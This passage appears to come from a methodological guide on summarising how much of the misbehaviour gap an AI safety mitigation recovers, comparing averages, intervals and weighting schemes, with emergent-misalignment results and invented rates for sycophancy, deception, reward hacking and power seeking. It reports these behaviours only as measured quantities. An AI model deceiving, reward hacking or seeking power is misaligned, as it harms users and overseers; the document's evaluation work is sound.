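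| Training data | Unmitigated | Reference | Persona vectors | Interleaving | Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 1.34 | 0.08 (147%) | 0.58 (128%) | 1.92 (78%) |
| Legal | 25.29 | 0.33 | 1.00 (97%) | 2.33 (92%) | 16.46 (35%) |
| Medical | 19.75 | 0.00 | 0.17 (99%) | 4.42 (78%) | 9.75 (51%) |
| Security | 26.25 | 0.12 | 1.75 (94%) | 1.38 (95%) | 17.88 (32%) |
| Average of ratios | | | 109.4% | 98.3% | 49.1% |
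| Ratio of averages | | | 98.4% | 90.6% | 39.8% |

The gap for code is 2.67 points, while the other three are between 20 and 26. Code therefore has a weight of 25% in the average of ratios but under 4% in the ratio of averages. All three defences had their highest recovery on code, so the average of ratios is 8 to 11 points higher for each.

With persona vectors, the defended model behaved better than the reference only on code, although the 109.4% average suggests that it usually did. Interleaving left more than a fifth of the medical gap unrecovered, but its average was still 98.3% because it recovered 128% of the gap on code.

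The code result for inoculation is also doubtful because some of the 78% recovery may come from harmful answers that became too incoherent to count as misaligned. The share of misaligned responses fell by 2.1 points, but the share of incoherent ones rose by 3.4. The average of ratios gives this row as much weight as any other.

The choice of average reverses the order of two defences in this study. Interleaving+ adds 5% benign data, as random interleaving does, but it selects examples that the original model predicts much better than deliberately misaligned models do. Its average of ratios is higher than that of random interleaving (99.9% against 98.3%), but its ratio of averages is slightly lower (90.2% against 90.6%). The code row causes the reversal, because its gap is so small that a difference of only 0.19 percentage points between the two rates changes recovery by 7 points. Without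 code, random interleaving leads slightly on both averages. Each rate comes from a single training run, so neither order is good evidence that one method is better.

The paper's headline figures use a different reference. They are average reductions of 96.6% for persona vectors and 94.3% for Interleaving++, a version of Interleaving+ that also filters out refusals. Both figures match an average of ratios with a rate of zero as the reference. The corresponding ratios of averages are close, at 96.0% and 94.9%, because both methods reduced misalignment by more than 92% on every dataset.

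The paper also underlines every result that cuts misalignment by at least 90% compared with the unmitigated model. Persona vectors passed on all four datasets, random interleaving on legal and security only, and inoculation on none. Because the test applies to each dataset separately, a very good result on code can't make up for a weaker one on medical advice. But the test records only a pass or a fail, so inoculation's 51% on medical and 32% on security both count as fails.

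The 90% marker also conflicts with the recovery figures on code. Random interleaving cut misalignment there by 85.5%, which fails the 90% test, although the resulting model misbehaved less often than the one trained on harmless code. Small discrepancies can also change whether a defence passes. A penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions, another of the defences, has a misalignment rate on the legal task of 2.21% in the main results and 2.96% in the tuning results at the same setting. The first is a 91% reduction, which passes, and the second is an 88% reduction, which fails.

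Either average can be the higher one. On the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, inoculation reduced misalignment by 61% on code and by 84% to 89% on the other datasets. The results for this model include no harmless-training rates, so the baseline here is zero. The average of ratios is then 79.6% and the ratio of averages is 85.0%. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 42.4% and 38.9%, respectively. The covariance changed sign between the two models even though the defence and datasets were the same, so a reader can't estimate one average from the other without knowing the gaps.

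### The same problem in survey statistics

Statisticians have long dealt with this choice. *Estimation of a Ratio and Ratio Estimators* (2025), a lecture on survey sampling, defines its target as the total of one variable divided by the total of another, which is the ratio of averages. *Design-Based Ratio Estimators and Central Limit Theorems for Clustered, Blocked RCTs* (2020) credits the covariance identity to Hartley and Ross (1954) and states it for the expected value of any ratio. If the numerator is the points removed and the denominator is the gap, the identity rearranges to the formula used for A. Statisticians use it to find the bias of an estimate, which is how far the estimate would be from the true value on average over repeated samples.

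The two averages can disagree even more than they do for A. *Computing the Fewest-turn Map Directions based on the Connectivity of Natural Roads* (2010) gives an example with ten pairs of values. Averaging the percentage differences puts the first series 50% above the second, while comparing the averages puts it 7% below. The paper recommends averaging each series before comparing them, because only the 7% correctly relates the two totals.

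The case for averaging before dividing is stronger when the data are repeated measurements of a single ratio. *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (2011) examines this in mass spectrometry, where researchers estimate the ratio of two quantities from many pairs of readings. The average of ratios has the same expected value as the ratio from one pair, so collecting more pairs doesn't reduce its bias. The ratio of averages is also biased, but its bias shrinks as more pairs are collected.

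The choice matters when a developer measures one row in several batches. Suppose the true rates for deception are 30% unmitigated, 10% for the reference and 20% with A, so recovery is 50%. By chance, the unmitigated model scores 35% in one small batch and 25% in another of the same size, while the other two rates match their true values in both. The recoveries are 15/25, or 60%, and 5/15, or 33%, which average 46.7%. Averaging the rates first gives the correct 50%, because the errors in the unmitigated rate cancel. Developers should therefore always use the ratio of averages to combine batches of the same row.

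The argument doesn't carry over directly to different failure types. Sycophancy and power seeking are not two noisy measurements of the same recovery, and the developer may care about these four types specifically, not as a random sample from a larger population. Both averages are then legitimate, but they summarize different things. The choice matters less when the individual ratios are nearly equal, because the two averages then nearly agree. Shalabh notes in *Ratio & Product Methods of Estimation* that a ratio estimate is also precise in this case.

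### The dispute over computer speed

A closer parallel is in computer architecture, where researchers run a set of programs on an old and a new machine, calculate the speedup for each program and want one number for the whole set. In *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace argued that taking the arithmetic mean of results normalised to a baseline leads to mistaken conclusions. They recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies the values instead of adding them.

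Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, disagreed with the remedy and argued for combining the raw results before normalising them. In his example, one computer takes 1 second for the first program and 1,000 seconds for the second, while another takes 20 seconds for each. The first computer takes 25 times as long to finish both, but converting the times into speeds and averaging them makes it look about ten times faster, because its speed on the first program is so high.

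John shows in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance* that the overall value of any ratio is the average of the individual ratios, weighted by their denominators. In one of her examples, five programs run 2, 1, 4, 0.8 and 1.25 times as fast on a new machine. The simple average of these speedups is 1.81, but total running time falls only from 2,000 seconds to 1,800, an overall speedup of 1.11. The simple average would be correct if every program took the same time on the new machine, just as the two recovery averages agree when the gaps are equal.

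*Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) goes further and calls the arithmetic average of normalised quantities always wrong and meaningless. In its example, the same data make a system look 2.6 times faster or 2.6 times slower, depending on which machine is the baseline. This happens because inverting a speedup means taking its reciprocal, and the average of reciprocals is not the reciprocal of the average. Recovery doesn't have this problem because the share remaining is one minus the share removed. A's average recovery is 38.75%, so its average share remaining is 100% minus 38.75%, or 61.25%. The objection to averaging percentages is therefore weaker for recovery than for speedups, although the result still depends on the reference.

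Smith's argument rests on the fact that seconds add up. Someone who runs both programs has to wait for the total time, whichever program takes longer. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, replies that this assumes people run the programs one after another. On one machine in a standard test suite, one program takes 503 seconds and another takes 113, but he argues that the first isn't 4.5 times as important. If proportional changes matter equally for every program, total time is the wrong measure. (Nematallah also rejects the arithmetic mean of normalised values and, like Fleming and Wallace, prefers the geometric mean.)

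For recovery, the choice again depends on whether percentage points from different rows add up to something the developer cares about. They do in the emergent misalignment study, because every model answered the same questions and the same judge graded the answers. The 39.8% figure is therefore a better summary of how much misbehaviour inoculation prevented than the 49.1% figure. Percentage points for sycophancy and power seeking add up only if the tests reflect how often each situation arises in use and a bad response does similar harm in both.

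A developer who can defend those assumptions should use the ratio of averages and choose A. If the assumptions are only partly true, the developer can set the weights deliberately. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook discussion of computer benchmarks, recommends measuring a real workload and weighting each program by how often it runs. If the developer lacks such information and the gaps are large enough to measure reliably, the average of ratios is the better default across failure types, and it favours B. Within each failure type, the developer should still combine the rates before calculating recovery.

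The developer should make this choice before seeing the results, because otherwise it is tempting to advertise A with 61.1% or B with 47.5%. The developer should also state which kind of average the published figure is. Nematallah found that most papers at MICRO 2023, a computer architecture conference, did not do this. If the developer also publishes the gap in each row, readers can calculate the other average.

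## Deal with small, noisy and negative gaps

Suppose the developer adds a fifth failure type, hallucination (stating made-up facts), but has only 200 prompts for it. The unmitigated model hallucinates on 3% of them, the reference model on 2% and the model with A on 4%. A's recovery in this row is (3 − 4)/(3 − 2), or −100%. A's average of ratios falls from 38.75% to 11%. Its ratio of averages falls only from 61.1% to 59.4%, because the new row contributes only 1 of the 96 percentage points of total gap.

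In counts, the unmitigated model hallucinated 6 times, the reference 4 times and the model with A 8 times. Each response from A is therefore worth 50 points of recovery in this row and 10 points in the five-row average. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{200} + \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{200}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points, which is larger than the gap itself. The developer can't tell from these results whether the unmitigated model hallucinates more than the reference, so the row can't support a percentage. For the gap to be three times its standard error, the developer would need about 4,400 prompts per model.

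The sign can change just as easily. If the reference model had hallucinated 7 times instead of 4, the gap would be −0.5 points and A's recovery would be (3 − 4)/(3 − 3.5), or 200%, although A would still have the worst rate of the three.

### Small gaps in a published study

Schreiber and Goldstein compared insecure-code and secure-code versions of GPT-4o. The gap between them was 23.1 points on a deception test and 13.4 points on the authors' own alignment benchmark, but only 0.96 points on StrongREJECT, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused 98.1% of them. On a test of 300 prompts, 0.96 points is about three responses, so a mitigation that changed one answer would seem to recover a third of the gap.

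Gaps also vary a lot within a benchmark. Among the eight open-ended questions commonly used in this field, the two models' alignment scores differed by 32.1 points on "What is your wish?" and by 2.1 points on the one where the user complains about a husband. If a developer made each question its own row, some rows would have almost no gap to recover.

Their claim that a lower learning rate eliminates 76.5% of misalignment starts from a gap of 2.38 points on a 10-point scale, which is large enough to divide by. But the percentage comes from one benchmark and one reduced learning rate, and the paper gives no interval for it. The very small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference in scores, but it doesn't show how far the true recovery might be from 76.5%.

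If the reported effect size of 0.77 standard deviations refers to the starting gap, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points. With 720 independent scores per model, a rough 95% interval for recovery would then run from about 63% to 90%. The real interval is probably wider, because the 720 scores come from three answers to each of 240 prompts, and a second training run could give a different gap.

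The starting gap of 2.38 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's benchmark results, where the insecure model scores 77.0% for alignment and the secure model 90.4%. That is a gap of 1.34 on the 10-point scale, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the starting gap were 1.34 and the remaining gap 0.56, recovery would be 58%. The lower learning rate probably did reduce misalignment substantially, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 76.5%.

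### What each remedy hides

Researchers have several ways to stop a small gap from dominating an average. The table shows A's average of ratios, including the hallucination row, under five treatments.

| Treatment | A's headline figure | What readers can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every row as it is | 11% | The −100% depends on two responses |
| Exclude rows with small gaps | 38.75% | Any real increase in hallucination |
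| Clip each recovery to 0–100% | 31% | Whether a 0% row was unchanged or got worse |
| Take the median | 15% | How good or bad the other rows were |
| Take the interquartile mean | 21.7% | The best and worst rows |

The simplest rule is to require **a minimum gap**. In *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits, Franz (2007) found that ordinary methods work when the denominator (here, the gap) is more than about three times its standard error. There is a stricter precedent in medicine, where researchers use a ratio to estimate how much of a treatment's effect a substitute measurement explains. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* warns that this ratio has wide confidence intervals unless the treatment effect is more than four times its standard error.

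Some drug trials use almost the same fraction as the recovered-gap percentage. They compare a new drug, an established drug and a placebo, and measure what share of the established drug's advantage over placebo the new drug retains. Tang, Yu and Tang (2014), in *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*, assess that share only once the established drug has been shown to beat placebo. For a recovered-gap percentage, this means confirming that the unmitigated model is worse than the reference before calculating how much A recovered.

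The developer has to fix the threshold in advance because it can determine whether A or B ranks higher. With 400 prompts per model, the power-seeking gap is 3.9 times its standard error, so a threshold of three keeps the power-seeking row and a threshold of four excludes it. B has the higher average of ratios when the row is included (47.5% to A's 38.75%), but A has the higher average when it is excluded (51.7% to B's 50%).

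Even a threshold fixed in advance tends to select rows where the unmitigated model did badly in the test by chance. Those chance results inflate both the gap and the apparent recovery. The developer can avoid this by using one batch of responses to decide which rows qualify and a fresh batch to calculate recovery.

A minimum gap also tends to exclude rare failures, including severe ones. If the unmitigated model fails in one conversation out of 200 and the reference never does, the gap reaches three standard errors only with about 1,800 prompts per model. For a severe failure, the developer should run the extra prompts instead of dropping the row.

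**Reporting the point change** keeps such a row visible. For hallucination, A's change is +1 point (95% interval −2.6 to +4.6). The interval shows how little the test revealed, and a point change makes sense even when the gap is zero. But a point change can't go into an average of percentages, and readers need the gap beside it to judge its size.

A significance test is a cruder alternative. To find the latest point in training at which a model was still safe, Schreiber and Goldstein chose the last checkpoint with no statistically significant difference between the insecure and secure versions. But a noisy test can miss a large difference. In their final results, they counted a gap of 1.34 points in one model as no emergent misalignment because its p-value was 0.205, but counted a smaller gap of 1.02 points in another as emergent misalignment.

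**Clipping** replaces negative recoveries with 0% and recoveries above 100% with 100%. The lower limit is hard to defend, because a mitigation that doubled hallucination would get the same score as one that did nothing. It can also make noise look like success. Suppose a mitigation has no real effect on hallucination, and by chance its measured recovery is equally likely to be −100% or 100%. Clipping raises the average recovery from 0% to 50%.

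An upper limit on recovery can be reasonable when exceeding the reference has little value. In the emergent misalignment study, capping random interleaving's 128% recovery on code at 100% lowers its average of ratios from 98.3% to 91.2%, close to its ratio of averages. But the cap biases noisy rows downwards, because it reduces overestimates above the limit and leaves underestimates unchanged.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar one-sided measure, the optimality gap, which counts how far scores fall short of a target and ignores any excess. Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error, often on video games. Researchers commonly rescale each game's score so that random play is 0 and an average human is 1, which is the recovery formula with different reference points. Two of the algorithms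 the paper examined had rescaled scores above 50 on one game, or more than 5,000% recovery, which inflated their averages over 55 games.

**The median and the interquartile mean** limit the influence of such extremes. The median is the middle value, so scores of zero on nearly half the games may not change it. Agarwal and colleagues also found it very noisy. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games and estimated that researchers would need 50 to 100 runs to measure a median reliably. Most published work used three to ten. They prefer the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It had much narrower confidence intervals than the median and detected the same improvement with fewer runs.

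The interquartile mean suits dozens of games better than five failure types. For A, dropping the highest and lowest rows removes sycophancy and hallucination, leaving a mean of (50 + 15 + 0)/3, or 21.7%. If A had raised hallucination from 3% to 40%, the interquartile mean would still be 21.7% and the median 15%. An extreme score often matters little in a game benchmark but may be the most important result in a safety evaluation.

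For the invented example, the best approach is to require a minimum gap of three standard errors and list percentage-point changes for the rows that fall short. The developer can then publish 38.75% for the four qualifying failure types, as long as they report in the same sentence that hallucination went from 3% to 4% on 200 prompts.

### Calculate an interval for one row

A row that passes the minimum still needs an interval, and the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" can mislead because equal errors in the unmitigated rate can change recovery by unequal amounts. Recovery equals one minus the remaining excess divided by the gap. With B, the power-seeking rates are 6% unmitigated, 4% mitigated and 1% for the reference, so recovery is 1 − 3/5, or 40%. Suppose the unmitigated rate is wrong by 2.4 points, about two standard errors, and the other rates are exact. If the true rate is 8.4%,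 recovery is 1 − 3/7.4, or 59%, which is 19 points higher. If it is 3.6%, recovery is 1 − 3/2.6, or −15%, which is 55 points lower.

This skew gets worse as the gap approaches zero. Franz explains that if the denominator follows a normal distribution, the ratio has no expected value or variance, because denominators near zero produce arbitrarily large ratios. In the extreme case, where the numerator and denominator are independent and both centre on zero, averaging many ratios gives a result as unpredictable as a single ratio.

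The developer should therefore combine repeated training runs before dividing, just as with batches of the same row. Schreiber and Goldstein trained most of their open-weight models with two random seeds, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a gap of 0.33 points with one seed and −0.37 with the other. If a mitigation raised its score by 0.2 points in both runs, recovery would be 61% and −54%. Averaging the gaps first gives −0.02 points, which shows that there was nothing to recover. Averaging the two percentages instead gives 3%, which looks like an ordinary weak result.

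Averaging individual ratios is risky even when the average denominator is clearly above zero. In Franz's simulations, intervals based on that method became less accurate as the sample grew from 20 pairs of readings to 500, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. Trimming the extreme ratios reduced the variability but did not remove the bias.

Fieller's interval, which dates from 1940, avoids dividing by the gap. For each possible recovery *c*, it tests whether the data are compatible with that value. If the true recovery is *c*, then (*u* − *m*) − *c*(*u* − *r*) should be zero apart from sampling error. The 95% interval contains every *c* for which

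$$\frac{\left|(u-m)-c(u-r)\right|}{\sqrt{(1-c)^2V_u+V_m+c^2V_r}} \le 1.96$$

where each *V* is the squared standard error of a rate, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the simpler version for a ratio of two independent averages. Recovery needs three terms because *u* appears in both differences.

With A, for example, the power-seeking rate stays at 6%, a change of 0 points, and the gap is 5 points. To test a recovery of 50%, the developer calculates 0 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.5 points. The standard error is 1.35 points, so the result is 1.85 standard errors from zero and 50% stays in the interval. For 60%, the result is 2.28 standard errors from zero, so 60% falls outside the interval. The table gives the full intervals for A, assuming that each model's answers are an independent sample.

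| Failure type | Gap in points | Gap divided by its standard error | Recovery with A | Fieller's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50 | 17.4 | 90% | 81% to 99% |
| Deception | 20 | 7.3 | 50% | 24% to 73% |
| Reward hacking | 20 | 8.3 | 15% | −17% to 39% |
| Power seeking | 5 | 3.9 | 0% | −111% to 53% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 0.6 | −100% | Every possible value |

The sycophancy interval is almost symmetrical, while the power-seeking interval extends twice as far below the estimate as above it. For hallucination, the test rejects no value of *c*. Fieller's method always gives an unbounded result when the gap is not significantly different from zero, although it sometimes excludes a range of values in the middle.

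Intervals for ratios sometimes need to be unbounded. Franz cites a proof that any method that always gives finite limits can be badly overconfident for some ratios. In one published dataset he reanalysed, where the denominator was barely significant, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method he tried put it below 10. Publishing a ratio only when its interval is finite also leads to overconfidence, because the published "95%" intervals can then contain the true value much less than 95% of the time.

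### Calculate an interval for the headline figure

Fieller's interval applies to one ratio, so it works for the ratio of averages but not the average of ratios. The bootstrap used earlier for single rows works for both. On each draw, the developer resamples the prompts within each row, keeping the three models' answers to each prompt together, and then combines the rows into a new headline figure.

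Again assuming independent samples, sampling error in the prompts gives A's average of ratios a standard error of about 10 points for the original four rows, mostly because of power seeking, and its ratio of averages a standard error of about 4 points. Some bootstrap draws may produce a gap of zero or less in a row. The developer shouldn't discard these draws, because if they are frequent, the row doesn't meet the minimum gap. Franz describes a modified bootstrap that resamples the test statistic in Fieller's method instead of the ratio, so it can give unbounded intervals where they are warranted.

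If the developer has trained several models with each method, the bootstrap should resample the training runs too. Agarwal and colleagues resampled runs separately within each game and found that this gave good intervals with ten runs per game but overly narrow ones with three. A developer with three runs should therefore expect the true uncertainty to be somewhat larger than the bootstrap estimate.

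All these intervals are calculated with the four failure types held fixed. They show how much the results could vary if someone repeated the same tests with new prompts or new training runs. A claim that A "reduces misbehaviour" in general also covers failure types that nobody tested, so to support it the developer needs to resample the rows as well. Each draw picks four rows with replacement, then resamples the prompts within them. A draw might include sycophancy three times and leave out power seeking.

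If the rows were chosen at random, A's average of ratios would have a standard error of 17 points even with no sampling error in the prompts. B's would be 4 points because its recoveries are more alike. Four rows are too few for a precise interval, and a developer who chose them deliberately can't treat them as a random sample of all possible failures. Still, with a standard error this large, the evidence for a general claim about A is weak.

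Just as a bootstrap of repeated answers should resample the prompts, a bootstrap of many measurements from a few tasks should resample the tasks. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), which studies how much information about a task can be recovered from a coding agent's report, does this because its 4,799 test questions come from only 37 tasks.

### Check for errors that cancel

A mitigation can have a narrow interval around 100% and still get most individual cases wrong. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, a study of benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Mitigations change how the model generates answers, aiming to restore the score it would have had without the leak.

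The usual measure compares a model's average score over all questions with that of a clean model that never saw those questions. If a mitigation leaves scores on half the questions 20 points too high and pushes scores on the other half 20 points too low, the difference between the averages is zero, even though the mitigation hasn't restored the clean model's score on any question.

To test how much this matters, Hou and colleagues trained a clean version of Llama-2-7B and a contaminated version that had seen 660 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They sampled 50 answers per question from each model to estimate its probability of solving the question. By the usual measure, an existing mitigation called LNE-blocking reduced the gap from 0.319 to 0.024, a recovery of 93%. Averaging the absolute difference on each question instead gives a reduction from 0.379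 to 0.188, or about 50%. The mitigation left some questions' solving probabilities too high and pushed others too low, by 0.104 and 0.084 respectively when averaged over all questions. Most of this cancelled out in the usual measure.

The researchers' preferred measure also groups questions by how often the clean model solves them and gives each group equal weight. Without this step, a mitigation that made the model fail every question would score better than no mitigation, because the clean model rarely solved many of the questions. On the grouped measure, LNE-blocking recovers only about 10%. Cancellation explains the drop from 93% to 50%, but the further drop to 10% depends on how the researchers weighted the questions.

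The lower figures are less damning for two reasons. Absolute differences count random noise as error, so even two batches of answers from the same clean model differed by 0.041 per question, and a perfect mitigation would recover only about 89% on the ungrouped measure. Hou and colleagues also designed a competing mitigation, which ranks first on the measure they propose but second on the usual one. The cancellation is still arithmetic and doesn't depend on which method is better.

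For misbehaviour, the developer should count only the remaining excess above the reference in each group, because absolute differences would also penalise a mitigation for reducing a rate below the reference. In the earlier sycophancy test, split equally between short and long prompts, the unmitigated rates were 70% and 50%, and the reference rate was 10% on both. If a stronger version of A reduced the rates to 0% and 20%, the average would fall from 60% to 10%, a recovery of exactly 100%. However, the model would still agree with false beliefs on long prompts twice as often as the reference does. The remaining excess would be 0 points for short prompts and 10 for long ones.

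## Decide how much each failure type counts

Suppose the developer tests both mitigations on two more sycophancy datasets and gets the same results as on the first. The table now has three rows for sycophancy and one for each of the other failure types. A's average of ratios rises from 38.75% to (90 + 90 + 90 + 50 + 15 + 0)/6, or 55.8%, while B's falls from 47.5% to 45%. A now scores higher than B, although neither mitigation has changed. Even one extra dataset would have put A ahead, by 49% to 46%.

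The order changes because weighting every row equally raises sycophancy's share from a quarter to a half. Every way of combining rows assigns weights, and an untested failure type gets a weight of zero.

An average with no stated weights also sets how much each type of failure counts relative to the others. If the gap is 5 points for power-seeking and 50 points for sycophancy, the four-row average of ratios counts one power-seeking response as much as ten sycophantic ones, while the ratio of averages counts the two kinds of response equally.

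### Count each failure type once

The developer can remove the effect of the extra datasets by first combining the results within each failure type. Sycophancy then has a single recovery of 90%, and A's average over the four types returns to 38.75%.

The same problem occurs in ordinary benchmarks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) point out that two of the 19 tasks in VTAB, an image-recognition benchmark, use the same pictures, which gives that kind of picture extra weight in the average. They suggest averaging within groups of related tasks first.

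Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured how much duplicate benchmarks change model rankings, using 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations. They added four exact copies of each of eight benchmarks, one benchmark at a time, and ranked the models again. With a plain average of standardised scores, the copies moved models by an average of 5.9 places. A method that also adjusts for benchmark difficulty reduced this to 1.9 places, and sharing weight among similar benchmarks reduced it to 0.6.

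Their rule for sharing weight also handles datasets that partly overlap. They rate the similarity of every pair of benchmarks from 0 to 1, based on written descriptions. Each benchmark's weight is one divided by the sum of its similarities to all the benchmarks, including itself. A benchmark unlike any other gets a weight of 1, and five identical benchmarks get a weight of 1/5 each.

If the developer rated sycophancy and deception as 0.5 similar and the other types as unrelated, those two would each have a weight of 1/1.5, or 0.67. A's average of ratios would be 32.5% and B's 47%. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) sets out conditions that rules for weighting by similarity should meet, for example that adding a near-copy of one task shouldn't affect the weights of unrelated tasks. It leaves the choice of similarity measure to the user, so someone still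 has to decide how similar the two failures are.

The developer should keep the extra sycophancy datasets, because new prompts make the sycophancy estimate more precise even when they don't increase its weight. Lin and Lin's results support keeping more data in general. Using all the benchmarks instead of a selected ten improved their predictions of model rankings on held-out benchmarks, raising the average correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. The improvement was no longer statistically significant after they removed benchmarks with inconsistent test settings.

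Missing results can distort an average that uses fixed dataset weights. If B has results on only one of the three sycophancy datasets and each dataset has a fixed weight of one third, sycophancy counts for less in B's average than in A's. B's average rises from 47.5% to 49% only because two results are missing. Lin and Lin found that fixed shares could even make rankings less stable than equal weights when few models had results on the copies. Calculating the shares separately for each model solved this problem. Combining results within each failure type first also solves it, because B's single sycophancy result then carries the full weight of its type.

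### Choose weights that fit the question

Four schemes are easy to defend, but they answer different questions.

| Weighting scheme | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per failure type | What share of the gap does the mitigation recover for a typical failure type? | 38.75% | 47.5% |
| Number of prompts, with 1,200 for sycophancy and 400 for each other type | What share of the excess misbehaviour in this test did it remove? | 75.9% | 43.1% |
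| Frequency in a general chat assistant | What share of the excess misbehaviour that users meet would it remove? | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Frequency in a coding assistant | The same, for a different product | 34.8% | 48.5% |
| Severity, with power seeking counted 100 times | What share of the excess harm would it remove? | 9.8% | 41.0% |

The first row is an average of ratios. The others use the ratio of averages with an explicit weight $w_i$ for each failure type:

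$$\text{weighted recovery} = \frac{\sum_i w_i g_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i g_i}$$

where $g_i$ is the gap and $R_i$ the recovery, as before.

**Equal weight per failure type** requires no information about users or harm, but it depends on how the developer defines the types. Splitting sycophancy into "agreeing with false beliefs" and "praising bad work" would double its weight, just as an extra dataset did, so the developer has to settle the list of types before testing.

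**Weighting by number of prompts** is the result of pooling all the responses. It makes sense within a failure type, where more prompts give a better estimate of the same quantity. Across types, the weights mostly reflect which prompts were easy to write or already available.

**Weighting by frequency in deployment** requires an estimate of how often each situation arises. In the chat example, sycophancy accounts for 70% of the opportunities for these four failures, deception for 20%, and reward hacking and power seeking for 5% each. In the coding example, reward hacking accounts for 75%, sycophancy and deception for 10% each, and power seeking for 5%. The same test results therefore favour A for the chat product and B for the coding product.

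*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies this idea to published refusal rates. The 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek LLM Chat model refused between 42% and 66% of harmful requests in each of four categories. Weighting the failures by how common each category is in real use made the figure for sexual content hundreds of times that for self-harm, because requests about self-harm were much rarer. The weighted figures help predict what users will encounter, but they leave out severity, and a self-harm failure could be far more serious than one involving sexual content.

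### Weight failures by severity

**Severity weights** represent the relative harm of one bad response of each type. If one power-seeking response is as harmful as 100 bad responses of any other type, the weighted gap is 50 + 20 + 20 + (100 × 5), or 590. A removes 45 + 10 + 3 + 0, or 58, which is 9.8% of the gap. B removes 20 + 12 + 10 + (100 × 2), or 242, which is 41%.

The developer should apply these weights to the ratio of averages, because that method adds up individual responses. In an average of ratios, a weight of 100 would make each percentage point of recovery on power seeking count 100 times as much as one on sycophancy. Since the power-seeking gap is a tenth the size of the sycophancy gap, one power-seeking response would then count as much as 1,000 sycophantic ones.

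Estimating harm in use also requires combining severity with frequency. The 9.8% is based on the assumption that all four situations arise equally often. Multiplying the severity weights by the frequencies for the chat assistant gives 51.8% for A and 41.4% for B, so A leads even though power seeking still has a severity weight of 100. In that product, opportunities for sycophancy are so much more common than opportunities for power seeking that they outweigh the difference in severity.

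Published severity scales are usually much narrower than 100 to 1. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific requests, rates each request's hazard from 1 to 5 and multiplies this by a score for how usable the model's answer is and how much new risk it adds. A refusal scores zero, while an answer rated highest for usability and added risk scores 5 for the most hazardous request and 1 for the least. In *MME-Safety* (2026), which tests models that read images as well as text, GPT-4o rates severity from 0 to 10, with 7 to 10 reserved for lethal or catastrophic consequences. Averaging these ratings counts a catastrophe as at most ten times as bad as the mildest harm.

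The choice of rating scale can change whether A or B leads. If power seeking gets the top rating and every other type gets a 1, A leads by 50.4% to 45.2% on the five-point scale, but B leads by 44.3% to 41.4% on the ten-point scale. A rating of 5 means worse than 4, but not necessarily five times as bad as 1. If the developer intends to multiply by the ratings, the raters need to judge how many minor harms would equal one severe harm.

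Large weights also magnify sampling error. In 400 prompts, the unmitigated model and the model with A each sought power 24 times, and the model with B did so 16 times. The difference between A and B is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5. When power seeking has a weight of 100, B's lead of 31 points depends almost entirely on its eight fewer power-seeking responses and is only about 1.2 times its standard error. The developer would need about 2,100 power-seeking prompts per model for a 2-point difference to reach three standard errors. It makes sense to spend more of the testing budget on failure types with high severity weights.

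### How far weights can move a result

A weighted average with non-negative weights lies between the lowest and highest values in it. A's average of ratios can therefore be anything from 0%, with all the weight on power seeking, to 90%, with all of it on sycophancy. B's can only range from 40% to 60%. The range is worth publishing because it shows how much the headline figure depends on the weights.

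The extreme weightings are unrealistic, but moderate changes matter too. If no failure type can have more than twice the weight of another, A's average ranges from 28.3% to 49.2% and B's from 45% to 50%. Doubling the weight of sycophancy is enough to reverse their order, because it has the same effect as adding one duplicate dataset.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, looked for the largest such effect in seven widely used benchmarks. They calculated what would happen if a share of each task's correct answers were replaced with random ones. This should leave the order of the models within a task unchanged, but it shrinks the differences between their scores, so the task counts for less in the average. They then searched for the combination of shares across tasks that changed the overall ranking most.

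On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six varied tasks, the largest change in a model's rank was 86% of the length of the ranking, or about 85 places out of 100. The largest change was 72% on GLUE and 33% on SuperGLUE, two language-understanding benchmarks whose tasks are more similar. These are worst cases, in which some tasks could lose nearly all their influence. But when every task on OpenLLM had to keep at least half its original answers, so that no weight was more than twice another, the largest change was still 45%.

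Across the benchmarks, rankings were less stable when the best models differed more from task to task. The correlation between these differences and instability was 0.96 on one measure of rank change and 0.77 on another. Rankings that combine failure types are likely to be among the less stable, because a mitigation designed for one kind of misbehaviour may do little for another, as is the case with A and B.

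Leaving out a task gives it a weight of zero. Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of 55 models on the eight SuperGLUE tasks and ranked the models on every possible set of four tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different versions of the top three. In the invented example, there are six ways to choose two of the four failure types. A has the higher average of ratios in the three pairs that include sycophancy, and B has the higher average in the other three.

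The units can also change the weights. Suppose the developer records sycophancy as marks out of 10 but leaves the other three as percentages. The sycophancy gap becomes 5 instead of 50, and A removes 4.5 of it. The ratio of averages falls from 61.1% to 35% for A and rises from 46.3% to 52% for B, while the average of ratios doesn't change.

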